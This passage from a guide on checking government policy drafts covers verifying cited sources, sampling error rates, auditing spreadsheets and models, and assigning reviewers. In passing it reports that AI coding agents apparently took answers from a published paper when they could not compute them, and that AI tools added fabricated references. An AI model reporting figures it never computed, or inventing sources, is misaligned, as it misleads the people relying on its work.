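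A conversation like this won't catch mistyped figures, since people who understand their subject mistype figures too. But it can show that nobody on the team has read a source the recommendation depends on, in which case the organiser should return the draft before any reviewer spends time on it.

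## Checking claims against their sources

An evidence file is of little use until someone opens the sources it lists. This source check is a separate task from expert judgment. The person doing it compares a sentence in the draft with, say, page 34 of an evaluation and decides whether they match, while an economist reviewing the housing report decides whether the evidence justifies a national subsidy.

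The organiser should have this check finished before the expert reviewers start. Otherwise they may spend a day arguing about what a false figure implies.

### How government auditors do it

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checks every line of its reports. GAO's *The Rigorous Process for Producing Fact-Based Information* (2019) describes two steps. In "indexing", the team that wrote the report links each sentence to the evidence behind it. In "referencing", an analyst from outside the team opens each link and approves or rejects the sentence.

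GAO's *Government Auditing Standards*, which also applies to many other public auditors, recommends referencing as one way to make a report accurate, but doesn't require it. In referencing, an experienced auditor who is independent of the audit checks that the facts, figures and dates are correct, that the evidence supports the findings, and that the conclusions follow logically. The check on conclusions overlaps with expert review.

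The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), which audits American military contractors, sets out its referencing procedure in a form, the *Independent Reference Review Checklist and Certification* (2011). The checker cannot be someone who worked on the audit or who reports directly to the supervisor in charge of it. She verifies every fact and all the arithmetic, lists the deficiencies, and signs only after seeing what the auditors did about them. Auditors who disagree with her must write down why, and unresolved disputes go up through as many as three more levels of management. If the report changes significantly after the check, it goes back to her before publication.

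Deloitte's Australian team needed that last rule most, because an AI tool added false references while formatting the finished report. A ministry could adopt the rule at almost no cost.

Referencing, like the evidence file, won't reveal a study that the authors left out. A checker in a hurry may also compare the draft with the passage copied into the file instead of with the source, so the organiser should insist that she open the source every time. GAO and DCAA describe the procedure but don't give a detection rate, so it is unclear how many errors referencing catches.

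GAO is still working out how to apply source checking to AI output. Its *AI Strategy* (2026) requires AI-generated content that informs GAO audits to be reviewed by a human, based on verifiable sources and accompanied by a disclosure. The strategy lists a "fact-verification standard" among its key documents, but GAO rates its progress in that area as "foundational", the lowest of three grades.

### The levels of a source check

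A source check has five levels. Doing them in order saves time, because a reviewer who finds that a cited report doesn't exist has no need to look for the cited page.

The checker first finds out whether the cited work exists. If the authors saved a copy, as the evidence file requires, this takes seconds. If they didn't, she can search a library catalogue, the journal's own index or the website of the supposed publisher. If she finds nothing, she should ask the authors for a copy before calling the reference fabricated.

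Next she compares the title, authors, year and publication with the official record to confirm that it is the right work. *HALLMARK*, a test of citation checkers (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), lists errors such as real authors paired with an invented title, a real title changed by a word or two, and a genuine identifier that leads to another paper. The version also matters in policy work, because an evaluation may appear first as a working paper and a year later as an article with different estimates, and the draft may cite one while taking its figures from the other.

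The third level is whether the source contains the claim. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) distinguishes major errors, in which the claim seriously misrepresents the source, from minor ones. In one example of a major error, authors made a firm statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. In a minor one, authors wrote "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The checker should record the two types separately because they need different responses.

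She will also come across secondary citations, where the cited work repeats a claim from another source. If the housing draft cites a review article for the effect of subsidies on evictions, the number in the review may differ from the one in the original study. She should check the original, at least when the recommendation depends on the number.

The fourth level is whether the draft uses the source fairly. The imaginary 2019 evaluation of rents covered only one city with few empty flats. A draft that applies its 30 per cent to the whole country without mentioning this would pass the third level and fail the fourth. The checker can find many such cases by reading the source's abstract, conclusions and section on limitations. It often takes an economist to judge whether a missing caveat matters, so the checker should pass doubtful rows on with the relevant passage attached. Asking the source's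 author whether the sentence is a fair account can also help.

Finally, she checks the source for retractions and corrections. Retractions of journal articles are fairly easy to find, but corrections are not. Farrah and Rabb (2019), in *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial*, looked up 127 articles that Canadian drug reviews had relied on and found that 19 per cent had a published correction. Six of the 38 corrected errors affected a study's conclusions. In one of the six, the authors had wrongly reported an improvement as statistically significant.

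Farrah and Rabb searched four databases, none of which listed all the corrections, and found six of the 26 notices only on the publishers' websites. Notices about major errors took an average of 333 days to appear, so a source with no notice when the analysts read it may have one by the time the report comes out. The checker should look at the publisher's page, and look again shortly before publication for the sources that matter most. Government reports are even harder to check, because an agency can replace the file. Deloitte's Australian report, for example, now exists in three versions.

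### What software can do in 2026

Software is useful mainly for the first two levels. Several free checkers look up every reference in a document in scholarly databases. Kim and colleagues tested 13 language models and other tools on 1,119 references, a little over half of them bad, and then tried more elaborate combinations. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five free checkers on three documents with 104 references, 33 of them bad. The table shows some of the results.

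| Checker | Tested by | Bad references found | Good references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the DOI, a publication's permanent identifier | Kim and colleagues | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory | Kim and colleagues | 48% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 from memory | Kim and colleagues | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | Kim and colleagues | 97% | 48% |
| Rule-based checker, with Sonnet 4.6 for uncertain cases | Kim and colleagues | 99% | 4% |
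| HalluCiteChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 55% | 28% |
| Hallucinator | Badalova and Mayr | 88% | 39% |
| RefChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 97% | 51% |

GPT-5.1 raises many false alarms even though it can search databases. Kim and colleagues found that it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, and every database lacks many real papers. They suggest flagging a reference only if several databases lack it or a record contradicts it. The two-stage checker avoids much of the problem by sending the language model only the cases that fixed rules cannot settle. Its 99 per cent result is probably too high, though, because the same team developed the rule-based part alongside the test, and they describe the result as an upper bound.

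If the housing report has 100 references and 5 are bad, the software would flag 4 or 5 of the bad ones and about 15 good ones at Sonnet 4.6's rates. At RefChecker's rates, it would flag nearly all the bad ones and 48 good ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that false alarms decide whether a checker is worth using. That is surely right for a conference with thousands of papers and a couple of bad references in every hundred, but a ministry with one report can handle false alarms more easily. At five minutes each, a research assistant can check 20 flagged references in under two hours, and even RefChecker's 53 in about four and a half.

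False alarms may well be more common for policy drafts than in these tests, because policy analyses rely heavily on ministry reports, court judgments and city evaluations, which scholarly databases cover patchily. Newer models should do better, but they won't fill the gaps in the databases. Models that check references without looking them up also tend to flag recent papers that weren't in their training data. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41 per cent of good references in the main test and 76 per cent in a set from 2024 and 2025.

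Anyone choosing a checker should ask what its developers tested it on. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports a tool's detection rate on a set containing only fabricated citations, and acknowledges that such a test cannot show how often the tool flags real citations as fabricated. The tool's results also varied from run to run, so a clean result may not repeat on the next run.

Software is much less dependable at the third level. Kim and colleagues tested only bibliographic details, because checking whether a source supports a claim requires the full text. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), which proposes a staged check for student dissertations, says that current tools are unreliable when real references are attached to wrong claims, and it uses spot checks for that stage.

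However, language models can read a paper well. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) describes a test in which four models and a panel of experts answered questions about 24 papers on a virus that may cause breast cancer. GPT-5's answers matched the experts' about as closely as the experts' answers matched one another. Two Gemini models were more lenient and too often accepted that a paper met a criterion for showing that the virus causes cancer. The models' most persistent weaknesses were in judging a study's methods and noticing contradictions within a paper, the skills the fourth level requires.

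This suggests dividing the work at the third level between an AI system and a human checker. The system gets the claim and the full source, and copies out the supporting passage or reports that there is none. The checker searches the saved file for the exact words, which exposes an invented passage, and then decides for herself whether the passage supports the claim. She reads fewer pages this way, but she should open the source herself whenever the system finds nothing, and for every claim that the recommendation depends on.

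### How often people misreport their sources

People also cite sources that don't support their claims when they work without AI, and their error rate is a useful baseline for judging an AI system. Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 cited claims in medical writing with their sources. They estimate that 16.9 per cent of the claims were wrong in some way and that 8.0 per cent had major errors. Results varied widely between studies, but more than three-quarters of the studies found errors in over a tenth of the claims they checked.

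The rate has hardly moved since the 1980s. An earlier analysis, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the total at 25.4 per cent, but the difference is mostly due to a change in counting. Many studies had reported how many references they checked without saying how often the text cited each one. After adjusting for repeated citations, the rate for the older set of studies was 17.0 per cent.

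These claims date from 1984 to 2022, so almost none can have come from a modern chatbot. Fabricated references are much rarer. Badalova and Mayr cite an estimate by Zhao and colleagues that 0.27 per cent of citations in a large biomedical archive in 2025 were hallucinated, as were 1.91 per cent on SSRN, where many social scientists post early drafts. The two kinds of study are not strictly comparable, but in medicine there are about 30 major misreadings for every invented reference, so a ministry that looks only for inventions will miss the more common problem.

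Two people who compare the same claim with the same source usually reach the same verdict. In the seven studies that measured this, agreement averaged 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Because checkers sometimes disagree, a second checker should look at any row that the authors dispute.

### What a sample can show

If the evidence file gives page numbers, a source check might take ten minutes. At that rate, checking all 150 rows of the housing report would take 25 hours, which is reasonable for a policy that costs over €70 million a year. Many organisers will have less time or a much longer report, and will check a random sample.

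The chance of finding a bad reference this way depends on how many there are. According to Tech Policy Press, media reports identified at least 6 fabricated references among the 67 in South Africa's draft AI policy. Suppose there were exactly 6, which leaves 61 good ones. If someone draws references at random, the first is good with probability 61/67, the second with probability 60/66, and so on down to 52/58 for the tenth. Multiplied together, these come to 0.36, so ten checks would have found at least one false reference with probability 0.64. In general, with B bad references among N and n random checks,

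P(at least one found) = 1 − C(N − B, n) / C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. The table applies the formula to South Africa's policy, the ENISA report and a housing report with one bad row.

| Document | Bad items | Random checks | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft policy | 6 of 67 | 10 | 64% |
| South Africa's draft policy | 6 of 67 | 20 | 89% |
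| ENISA report | 26 of 492 | 20 | 67% |
| ENISA report | 26 of 492 | 50 | 94% |
| Housing report | 1 of 150 | 20 | 13% |

An afternoon of checking sources would very probably have exposed the problems in the South African policy before it was published, and a day would have done the same for ENISA.

A clean sample is much weaker evidence. If a share p of a long draft is bad, the chance that n random checks are all clean is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest error rate reasonably compatible with a clean result. For small p, the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 20 clean checks, the error rate could still be as high as 15 per cent, or 22 of the housing report's 150 rows. The exact calculation for a draft of that length gives 19. To bring the limit down to 1 per cent, the organiser would need about 300 clean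 checks, twice the number of rows in the report.

The formula also assumes the checker recognises every bad row she opens. If she recognises only three in four, the limit rises to about 4/n.

So checking a sample can show that a draft is unreliable, but not that it is sound. One fabricated reference proves that nobody read that source, whatever the other 149 rows are like, and it casts doubt on everything else the same people handled. Twenty good rows prove only that those 20 are good. The last line of the table shows the danger, because the one bad row may be the count of 40,000 eligible households.

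### Choosing which claims to check

The organiser can avoid this by checking every claim that the recommendation depends on and sampling only the rest. Suppose the recommendation depends on 30 of the 150 rows, and that 3 of those 30 are bad, as are 9 of the other 120. The organiser has ten hours, enough for 60 checks. If she picks all 60 rows at random, she has only a 6 per cent chance of including all three bad rows that the recommendation depends on. If she checks the 30 important rows and a random 30 of the others, she will include all three and can expect to find about two of the other nine.

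The authors fill in the evidence file's importance field, but they may not see which of their assumptions matter, so the organiser should work backwards from the recommendation herself. Extending the subsidy for five years is a good idea only if tenants keep most of the money and the country can afford it. The first condition depends on the evaluations of rents. The second depends on the cost estimate, which in turn depends on the number of households. She should add each number or study she reaches to the list.

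She can then add rows that look risky for other reasons. These might include claims where the authors badly needed a citation and evidence was scarce, as in the American grant notices on body literacy, and rows where software changed the text after the last human check. But she has to estimate the error rate from the random rows alone, because hand-picked rows will make the draft look worse than it is. She should also draw the random rows herself after the file arrives, so that the authors cannot know which ones to check more carefully.

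### When to return the draft

An organiser should decide what result will send a draft back before the check begins, because by the time she finds an error, a publication date will be set and a minister will be waiting. The medical studies show why returning a draft at the first mistake would not work. If 8 per cent of an ordinary draft's claims are seriously wrong, 20 random checks have an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one. The ministry would return most drafts, and its analysts would soon stop taking returns seriously.

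A better rule treats fabrications more strictly than misreadings:

| What the checker finds | What the organiser does |
|---|---|
| A fabricated reference or invented quotation in any row, once the authors have had a chance to produce the source | Returns the whole draft |
| Three or more serious misreadings in the first 20 random rows | Returns the whole draft |
| A serious misreading in a row that the recommendation depends on | Holds the expert review until the authors correct it and state whether the recommendation changes |
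| One or two serious misreadings in other rows, or any number of minor errors | Asks for corrections while the review goes ahead |

With a threshold of three, a draft with 8 per cent of its claims seriously wrong has a 21 per cent chance of being returned, and one with 25 per cent wrong has a 91 per cent chance. A ministry that wants to be stricter can set the threshold at two, but it will then also return about half of the drafts with 8 per cent of their claims wrong. The checker can stop at the third misreading, so the worst drafts take the least time to check.

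Authors who get a draft back should recheck every row, not just those where the checker found errors. Otherwise they will correct three errors and leave the other 30. When the draft returns, the organiser draws a new random sample, because the rows in the old one are now the most carefully checked in the file. She also gives the expert reviewers a list of the checked rows, with the level and result of each check, so that nobody assumes the remaining rows are correct.

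## Checking calculations, code and models

A source check can confirm every input to a calculation without testing the calculation itself. In the housing report, it would confirm that the draft copied the count of 40,000 households correctly from the script's output, but it would not reveal that the script had dropped 12,000 households.

A programming error often causes a crash, but a spreadsheet error usually just produces a wrong number, which users may not recognise as wrong (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010, *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*). Someone who reads only the report is even less able to spot the error, because she sees the number but not the formula.

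A description of the method is of limited help to reviewers because it can omit choices that change the sample. In one published study of survey data, the researchers had to decide how to treat incomes of 999,996, the value the survey used for "no answer". Their archived code shows what they did, but neither the paper nor its supplement mentions it. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports that this and three similar choices changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents when AI systems redid the analysis from the text.

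To check a calculation, a reviewer needs the raw data, the code or the spreadsheet with its formulas intact, a list of assumptions and a version log. The evidence file lists the script that produced each figure, but the reviewer must also be able to run it. The version log matters because analysts often keep changing a model while their colleagues write the report, so the draft may contain results from before the last correction.

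### The West Coast rail franchise

In 2012 the UK Department for Transport held a competition for a franchise to run trains on the West Coast Main Line for more than 13 years. The companies that run such franchises have little capital, so a recession can bankrupt one and leave the government to run the trains. The department therefore planned to make the parent companies of risky bidders commit to lending them money. On 15 August it announced that it would award the franchise to a company called First over its rival Virgin. On 3 October the transport secretary cancelled the competition because of technical flaws in how officials had set the loan amounts.

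Sam Laidlaw, a businessman on the Department for Transport's board, investigated. The department's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) explains that officials calculated loans using a model they had built for a different purpose, which contained 500 economic scenarios. For each bid, they were supposed to raise the loan until the company went bust in no more than 4.4 per cent of the scenarios.

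The model's results were in 2010 prices, but officials read them as cash amounts and so understated the loans by nearly 50 per cent. The model also assumed that a 1 per cent fall in national income would cut revenue by about 1.4 per cent, but the department had told bidders it would use 1.8 per cent when it adjusted their forecasts for risk. At 1.8 per cent, some loans would have had to be two or three times as large. With the loans the department actually requested, the risk of default could have been about 30 per cent.

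Besides these errors, a committee of officials set the loans partly by its own judgment, at £190 million for First and £40 million for Virgin, although the department had promised bidders that it would follow the model. Later papers to senior officials and the minister still stated that the loan kept the probability of default at 4.4 per cent. That was false because the committee had departed from the method, and the model's own figures would have missed the target anyway, but readers could not have discovered either problem from the statement alone.

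The department had kept the model from bidders, who had the strongest motive to test it, partly because it feared they would challenge it. Officials recalled an internal review, but Laidlaw found no record of a model audit. One of the formal findings in the inquiry's own report describes the price error the wrong way round. A careful reader can catch that mistake by comparing the finding with two earlier passages, but would have needed the model to catch the department's error.

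### The Macpherson review and the AQuA Book

After the cancellation, the head of the Treasury, Nicholas Macpherson, reviewed how the whole government checked its models. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) counted just under 500 models that important decisions depended on. Nearly all had basic checks, such as testing by the developer and review by a colleague. Only about a third had been audited, internally or externally, though according to the review not every model needed an audit.

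Many of the people Macpherson's team interviewed saw lack of time as the biggest obstacle to good checking. The review recommended that every important model have one named senior owner, and that advice to ministers summarise the checks analysts had done. If there was no time for proper checks, the advice should include that fact. The review also warned against assuming a model that suited one project would suit the next, the mistake the transport department had made.

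The government then published a handbook for its analysts in 2015. The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), defines four roles. The commissioner asks for the analysis and agrees on the questions it must answer. The analyst designs it, carries it out and does the first checks. The assurer reviews those checks, adds others where necessary and reports errors. The approver examines the work of both and confirms that the checking was adequate. In a quick job, one person may hold several roles, but the analyst can never also be the assurer.

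For the housing report, the commissioner might be the head of housing policy, and the assurer might be an economist from another ministry who did not work on the estimate. The assurer would start with the handbook's assumptions log, which records each assumption, its effect and reliability, and who made it, when and why. A similar log for the rail model, with a column for units, would have shown "2010 prices" to anyone who used the model's results.

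Under the handbook, all analysis must have some independent checking, but the amount should match the stakes. Analysts rate how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. A simple calculation with a minor influence on a decision doesn't justify months of checking, while complex or novel analysis behind a major decision may need an outside reviewer. If the risk is high, analysts must consider further checks or, if those are impossible, abandoning the analysis. When time is short, they should check the riskiest parts first and tell the commissioner what risks remain. The housing ministry might have someone rebuild the cost estimate but only spot-check a table of average flat sizes.

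The new edition covers AI mainly as a "black box", a model whose inner workings people cannot easily see. It recommends testing such a model on data not used to build it, having subject experts check its results, and repeating the tests as conditions change. This guidance suits a ministry that uses machine learning to predict evictions. The edition has no separate rules for an analyst who asks a chatbot to write a script that counts households, but its general rules on code and independent checking still apply. Those rules are probably more useful here than the black-box guidance, because the assurer can read the script line by line.

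### Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet

Academic economists make spreadsheet errors too. In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies shrank by an average of 0.1 per cent a year when public debt exceeded 90 per cent of national income. Politicians cited the paper to argue for spending cuts. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, couldn't reproduce the result and asked the economists for their spreadsheet. The formula for the average stopped five rows early, leaving out five countries.

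In 2013 Herndon and two of his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, calculated that these economies had actually grown by 2.2 per cent a year. The missing rows explained only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Most of it came from years that Reinhart and Rogoff had left out and from their weighting, which gave a single bad year in New Zealand as much influence as 19 years in Britain. They admitted the formula error but defended the weighting. Anyone who clicked on the cell could have seen that the formula's range was too short. Economists can argue about the weighting, but they needed the spreadsheet to see how it had affected the result.

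### How many errors inspectors find

Reviewers who have the spreadsheet still miss errors. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, asked 60 students to inspect one with eight planted errors. Working alone, they found 63 per cent of the errors. They then met in groups of three and reported 83 per cent, but the groups found no errors that a member hadn't already found alone. One group left out an error that a member had found.

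If every error had been equally easy to see and the students had found them independently, three students together would have missed 0.37³, or 5 per cent. The groups missed 17 per cent, so some errors must have been hard for nearly everyone to see. A fourth inspector with the same training would probably miss most of those too. An organiser can save time by having inspectors work separately and merging their lists, then use the time saved for a different kind of check.

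Experience helps people correct some errors. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) gave 13 professionals and 34 students a spreadsheet with 42 planted errors. The professionals corrected 72 per cent of the errors and the students 58 per cent. Participants who looked at more cells corrected more errors.

One formula tested whether office expenses exceeded 7,000, although the instructions on the sheet set the limit at 70,000. This error was corrected by 38 per cent of the professionals and 58 per cent of the students. Perhaps the professionals understood the formula so quickly that they didn't check the number in it. Another error was a faulty reference to another sheet, which 38 per cent of the professionals corrected and a further 46 per cent noticed but corrected wrongly. The assurer should therefore check the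 repaired version as well.

Professional programmers do no better on their own. Aurigemma and Panko report that software engineers working alone find 40 to 60 per cent of errors on average, while a round of formal team inspection finds 60 to 80 per cent. Such teams cover only about 100 lines in a session of up to two hours, because longer inspections find a smaller share of the errors. Commercial spreadsheet inspections take three to five people about 50 hours each.

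These rates are well above the roughly 30 per cent for medical referees, but the errors were different, and many of these inspectors had little to do except look for them. Automatic checkers are no substitute for human inspectors. In an experiment by Anderson that Aurigemma and Panko describe, software flagged 82 per cent of numbers stored as text, which people usually missed, but only 18 per cent of omitted variables, of which people found 58 per cent. When Aurigemma and Panko tried two such tools on mistakes students had made naturally, the tools were almost useless.

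### Four checks on one calculation

Suppose the housing report also considers insulating public flats. The work would cost €160 million now and save €10 million a year for 20 years. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so the analysts discount the savings at 4 per cent a year. The draft reads: "The discounted savings are worth €192 million, €32 million more than the programme costs." This looks plausible because the total is below the undiscounted €200 million and the subtraction is correct.

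The correct formula divides the saving in year t by 1.04ᵗ:

Value today = 10/1.04 + 10/1.04² + … + 10/1.04²⁰ = €136 million.

When an analyst copied the formula along the row, the cell reference for t stayed fixed on year 1. The spreadsheet therefore divides each of the 20 annual savings by 1.04, which gives a total of €192 million. With correct discounting, the programme would lose €24 million.

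A reviewer can expose the error with a pocket calculator. The savings arrive after ten and a half years on average, and 1.04 to the power of 10.5 is about 1.5. Dividing €200 million by 1.5 gives about €133 million. This estimate is slightly too low, but close enough to show that €192 million can't be right.

She could also test the spreadsheet with extreme inputs. At a discount rate of 100 per cent, each year's saving is worth half as much as the one before, so the 20 savings should total about €10 million. The faulty spreadsheet gives €100 million. A rate of zero would not expose the error, because the correct and faulty spreadsheets would both give €200 million.

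The third check is to rerun the authors' code on their data. The fourth is to have someone rebuild the calculation from the raw data and a description of the question, without seeing the original code. The table compares all four checks on this error and on the missing households, and gives rough guesses of how long each would take.

| Check | Time | Discounting error | 12,000 missing households |
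|---|---|---|---|
| **Recompute the headline figure by hand** | 15 minutes | Found | Missed, because 40,000 × €150 × 12 is €72 million |
| **Test extreme inputs** | 2 hours | Found at a rate of 100%, missed at zero | Found if the test data include blank incomes |
| **Rerun the code** | Half a day | Missed, because it gives €192 million again | Missed, unless she compares the number of rows before and after |
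| **Rebuild independently** | Several days | Found, unless the second analyst makes the same mistake | Found, unless the second analyst also drops blank incomes |

Rerunning the code is a poor way to find mistakes in the analysis because it repeats them. It is still worth doing because it finds errors that the other checks can miss, such as a figure typed in by hand or copied from an old version. It will also expose numbers that an AI system wrote without running any code.

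The organiser should go through the checks in this order and stop when the stakes no longer justify the next one. She should apply the first check to every headline figure. For a programme of more than €70 million a year, rebuilding the estimate is worth several days' work. Before comparing results, the second analyst should write down how she treated missing values, or she may adjust her version until it agrees with the original.

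### AI systems as checkers of code

AI systems could make the last two checks much less work. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment so far, which randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. The teams tried to reproduce results from leading social science journals and find errors in the code. Some worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with minimal oversight.

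The human-only teams reproduced 94 per cent of the results, the AI-assisted teams 91 per cent and the AI-led teams 37 per cent. The first two groups performed about equally well on most measures, but the human-only teams found significantly more major coding errors. An assistant that helps a team run the code doesn't necessarily help it find errors in the code. The AI-led teams found the fewest errors and took longer.

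The 37 per cent is out of date. An earlier version of the study, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), appeared in January 2025, so the ChatGPT it tested is at least about two years old. Since then, companies have released coding agents, which write programs, run them and correct them without step-by-step help. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two, Claude Code and Codex, on 221 tasks for which the original data and code were available or demonstrably incomplete. Both reproduced a large share of the findings, and Claude Code did substantially better than Codex.

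Giving the agents the published paper as well improved their results slightly, but it biased them on tasks where missing data made reproduction impossible. Presumably they took answers from the paper when they could not compute them from the data. A ministry that uses an agent to rerun its code should therefore withhold the draft until the agent has reported its figures.

Rebuilding a result without the original code is harder. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), just over 40 per cent of the estimates that the strongest models produced matched the originals exactly after rounding. At that rate, if a ministry submitted 20 correct estimates, about 12 might not match exactly. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask a question, but it doesn't prove an error. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* traced most of the persistent mismatches it examined to choices that the original paper hadn't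 documented or to inconsistencies in the published values.

The housing ministry could have an agent rebuild the cost estimate ten times from the raw data and the draft's description of the method. If six runs count 52,000 households and four count 40,000, the description doesn't specify how to treat blank incomes, and the assurer knows to read the line of the script that handles them. If all ten count 40,000, she should still check the data, because the runs may all have dropped the same rows.

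## Choosing reviewers and dividing the work

Once someone has checked the sources and calculations, the organiser must decide how many experts should read the draft and what to ask of each. Suppose each reviewer finds a particular error with probability p, whatever the others find. All k reviewers then miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

P(at least one finds it) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At the *BMJ* reviewers' rate of 29 per cent, at least one of three reviewers would find the error 64 per cent of the time, and at least one of six would find it 87 per cent of the time. But that rate is an average, and some errors are much easier to see than others.

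| Chance that one reviewer finds the error | Three reviewers | Six reviewers | Ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 29% | 64% | 87% | 97% |
| 5% | 14% | 26% | 40% |

Suppose the housing draft has nine easy errors and eleven hard ones. Each reviewer has a 60 per cent chance of finding any given easy error and a 5 per cent chance of finding any given hard one, so on average a reviewer finds about 30 per cent of the 20 errors. An organiser who puts that average into the formula will expect three reviewers to find 13 errors, but they will find about 10. Doubling the panel to six adds only about two more, because the first three reviewers will already have found nearly all the easy errors.

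The formula also assumes that one reviewer's misses are unrelated to another's. Three housing economists who trained similarly will tend to miss the same errors, as Panko's students often did when inspecting a spreadsheet. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reports that an outside reviewer found values the neuroscientist Jan Wessel had copied wrongly into a literature review, so Wessel had trainees recheck every paper in it. They found more mistakes and made some new ones. Wessel calculated a 52 per cent chance that he and a trainee had both made the same error at least once without catching it.

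If none of the economists opens the code, none of them will find the missing households, however many review the analysis.

### Overlapping and assigned review

In overlapping review, everyone reads the whole draft and comments on whatever they notice. In assigned review, each person is responsible for checking particular claims or one type of error. The source check and the independent rebuilding of the cost estimate are already assigned reviews.

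Suppose the 20 errors consist of 8 in reasoning, 7 in sources and numbers, and 5 in code. Three economists who each find 29 per cent of the reasoning errors, and nothing else, will together find about 5 of the 20. If two of them are replaced by a research assistant who catches three-quarters of the errors in sources and numbers and a programmer who catches 63 per cent of the code errors, the rate for Panko's students working alone, the team will find between 10 and 11. Only two or three of those will be reasoning errors, though. It is worth having several reviewers check the same work when it requires judgment and people often miss things. When there is a definite procedure to follow, making one person responsible for it will usually help more than adding a third general reader.

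Reviewers often skip checks nobody has assigned to them. *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process* reports a survey of 676 people who had recently reviewed a clinical trial for a journal. Only a third had looked at the public register where researchers record their plans before a trial starts. Most of the others said the record was difficult or inconvenient to get to. An editor could have fixed that by sending a link. Reviewers who found discrepancies nearly always mentioned them.

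The best evidence for assigning such checks comes from Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*. They recruited 119 students and junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial and gave each a short online course and one manuscript. The novices used an online tool to check whether eight parts of the report, such as how the trial assigned patients to treatments, included every required detail. They also compared the main outcome in the manuscript with the one in the trial register. The instructions allowed half an hour for both checks. Chauvin and colleagues compared the novices' answers with the journal reviewers' reports on the same manuscripts, using the judgment of experienced specialists as the standard.

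| | Novices with one task and a tool | The journals' usual reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| **Incomplete items they reported** | 86% | 20% |
| **Complete items they wrongly reported** | 39% | 23% |
| **Changed main outcomes they reported** | 61% | 11% |
| **Unchanged main outcomes they wrongly reported** | 23% | 2% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the usual reviewers, who did not know they would be scored on these items and may have noticed gaps without mentioning them. It also can't separate the effects of the course, the tool and the assignment. And the novices raised more false alarms, so somebody has to sort their reports before the authors see them. Still, the novices found four times as many gaps as the journals' reviewers, which suggests that a ministry need not use its scarce economists for this kind of work.

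Asking busy reviewers to do the same check on top of their other work doesn't seem to help. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two randomised trials, covering 421 published manuscripts, in which journals emailed some reviewers a list of ten items to check. Published trial reports covered 69 per cent of the items properly with the email and 67 per cent without it, a difference that could be chance. For published trial plans, the figure was about 46 per cent either way. Reviewers can easily skim an email, whereas Chauvin's novices had to enter yes or no for every point. The measures also differ, because Speich and colleagues looked at the published articles, and authors may have ignored some of the reviewers' requests.

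Authors seem willing to accept reviewers assigned to a single task. For *Discrepancy review* (2022), two journals added reviewers whose only job was to compare 21 manuscripts with their registered plans. The manuscripts' authors dealt with most of the comments, and nobody objected to a larger trial. The study tested whether the arrangement was workable but did not test its effect on the quality of the papers.

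### Adding a statistician or a checklist

*Statistical reviewers improve reporting in biomedical articles* (Cobo et al., 2007) tested two additions to ordinary review at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal. The researchers randomly assigned 129 manuscripts to get a statistical reviewer, a suggestion that the ordinary reviewers use a reporting checklist, both, or neither. Two assessors who did not know the assignments scored the quality of the first and final versions. Scores improved by 5.5 points more with a statistical reviewer than without one. Suggesting the checklist added 0.9 points, which could be chance.

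*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce and colleagues, 2016), the meta-analysis that also found no benefit from training, combined this trial with similar ones. Across 105 manuscripts, adding a statistician improved the final version by 0.58 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98). Checklists may help somewhat, but their estimated effect was 0.19, with an interval that includes zero (−0.22 to 0.61).

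All these manuscripts came from the same journal, and the same research team ran the trials. Also, the scale measures how fully and clearly a paper describes the research, not whether the research is correct. A report that clearly states a wrong household count and fully describes its method could score well. The result therefore supports adding a statistician to the panel, but it can't be used to estimate how many extra errors she will find.

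A statistician probably helps because she can do work the other reviewers can't, while a checklist gives those reviewers more to do. Proctor, Dada and colleagues (2023), in *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training*, cite evidence that editors give higher ratings to reviews by people with a background in statistics or epidemiology. They also note that editors agree only modestly when rating the same review, so a ministry shouldn't choose reviewers by reputation alone.

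### Instructions for the panel

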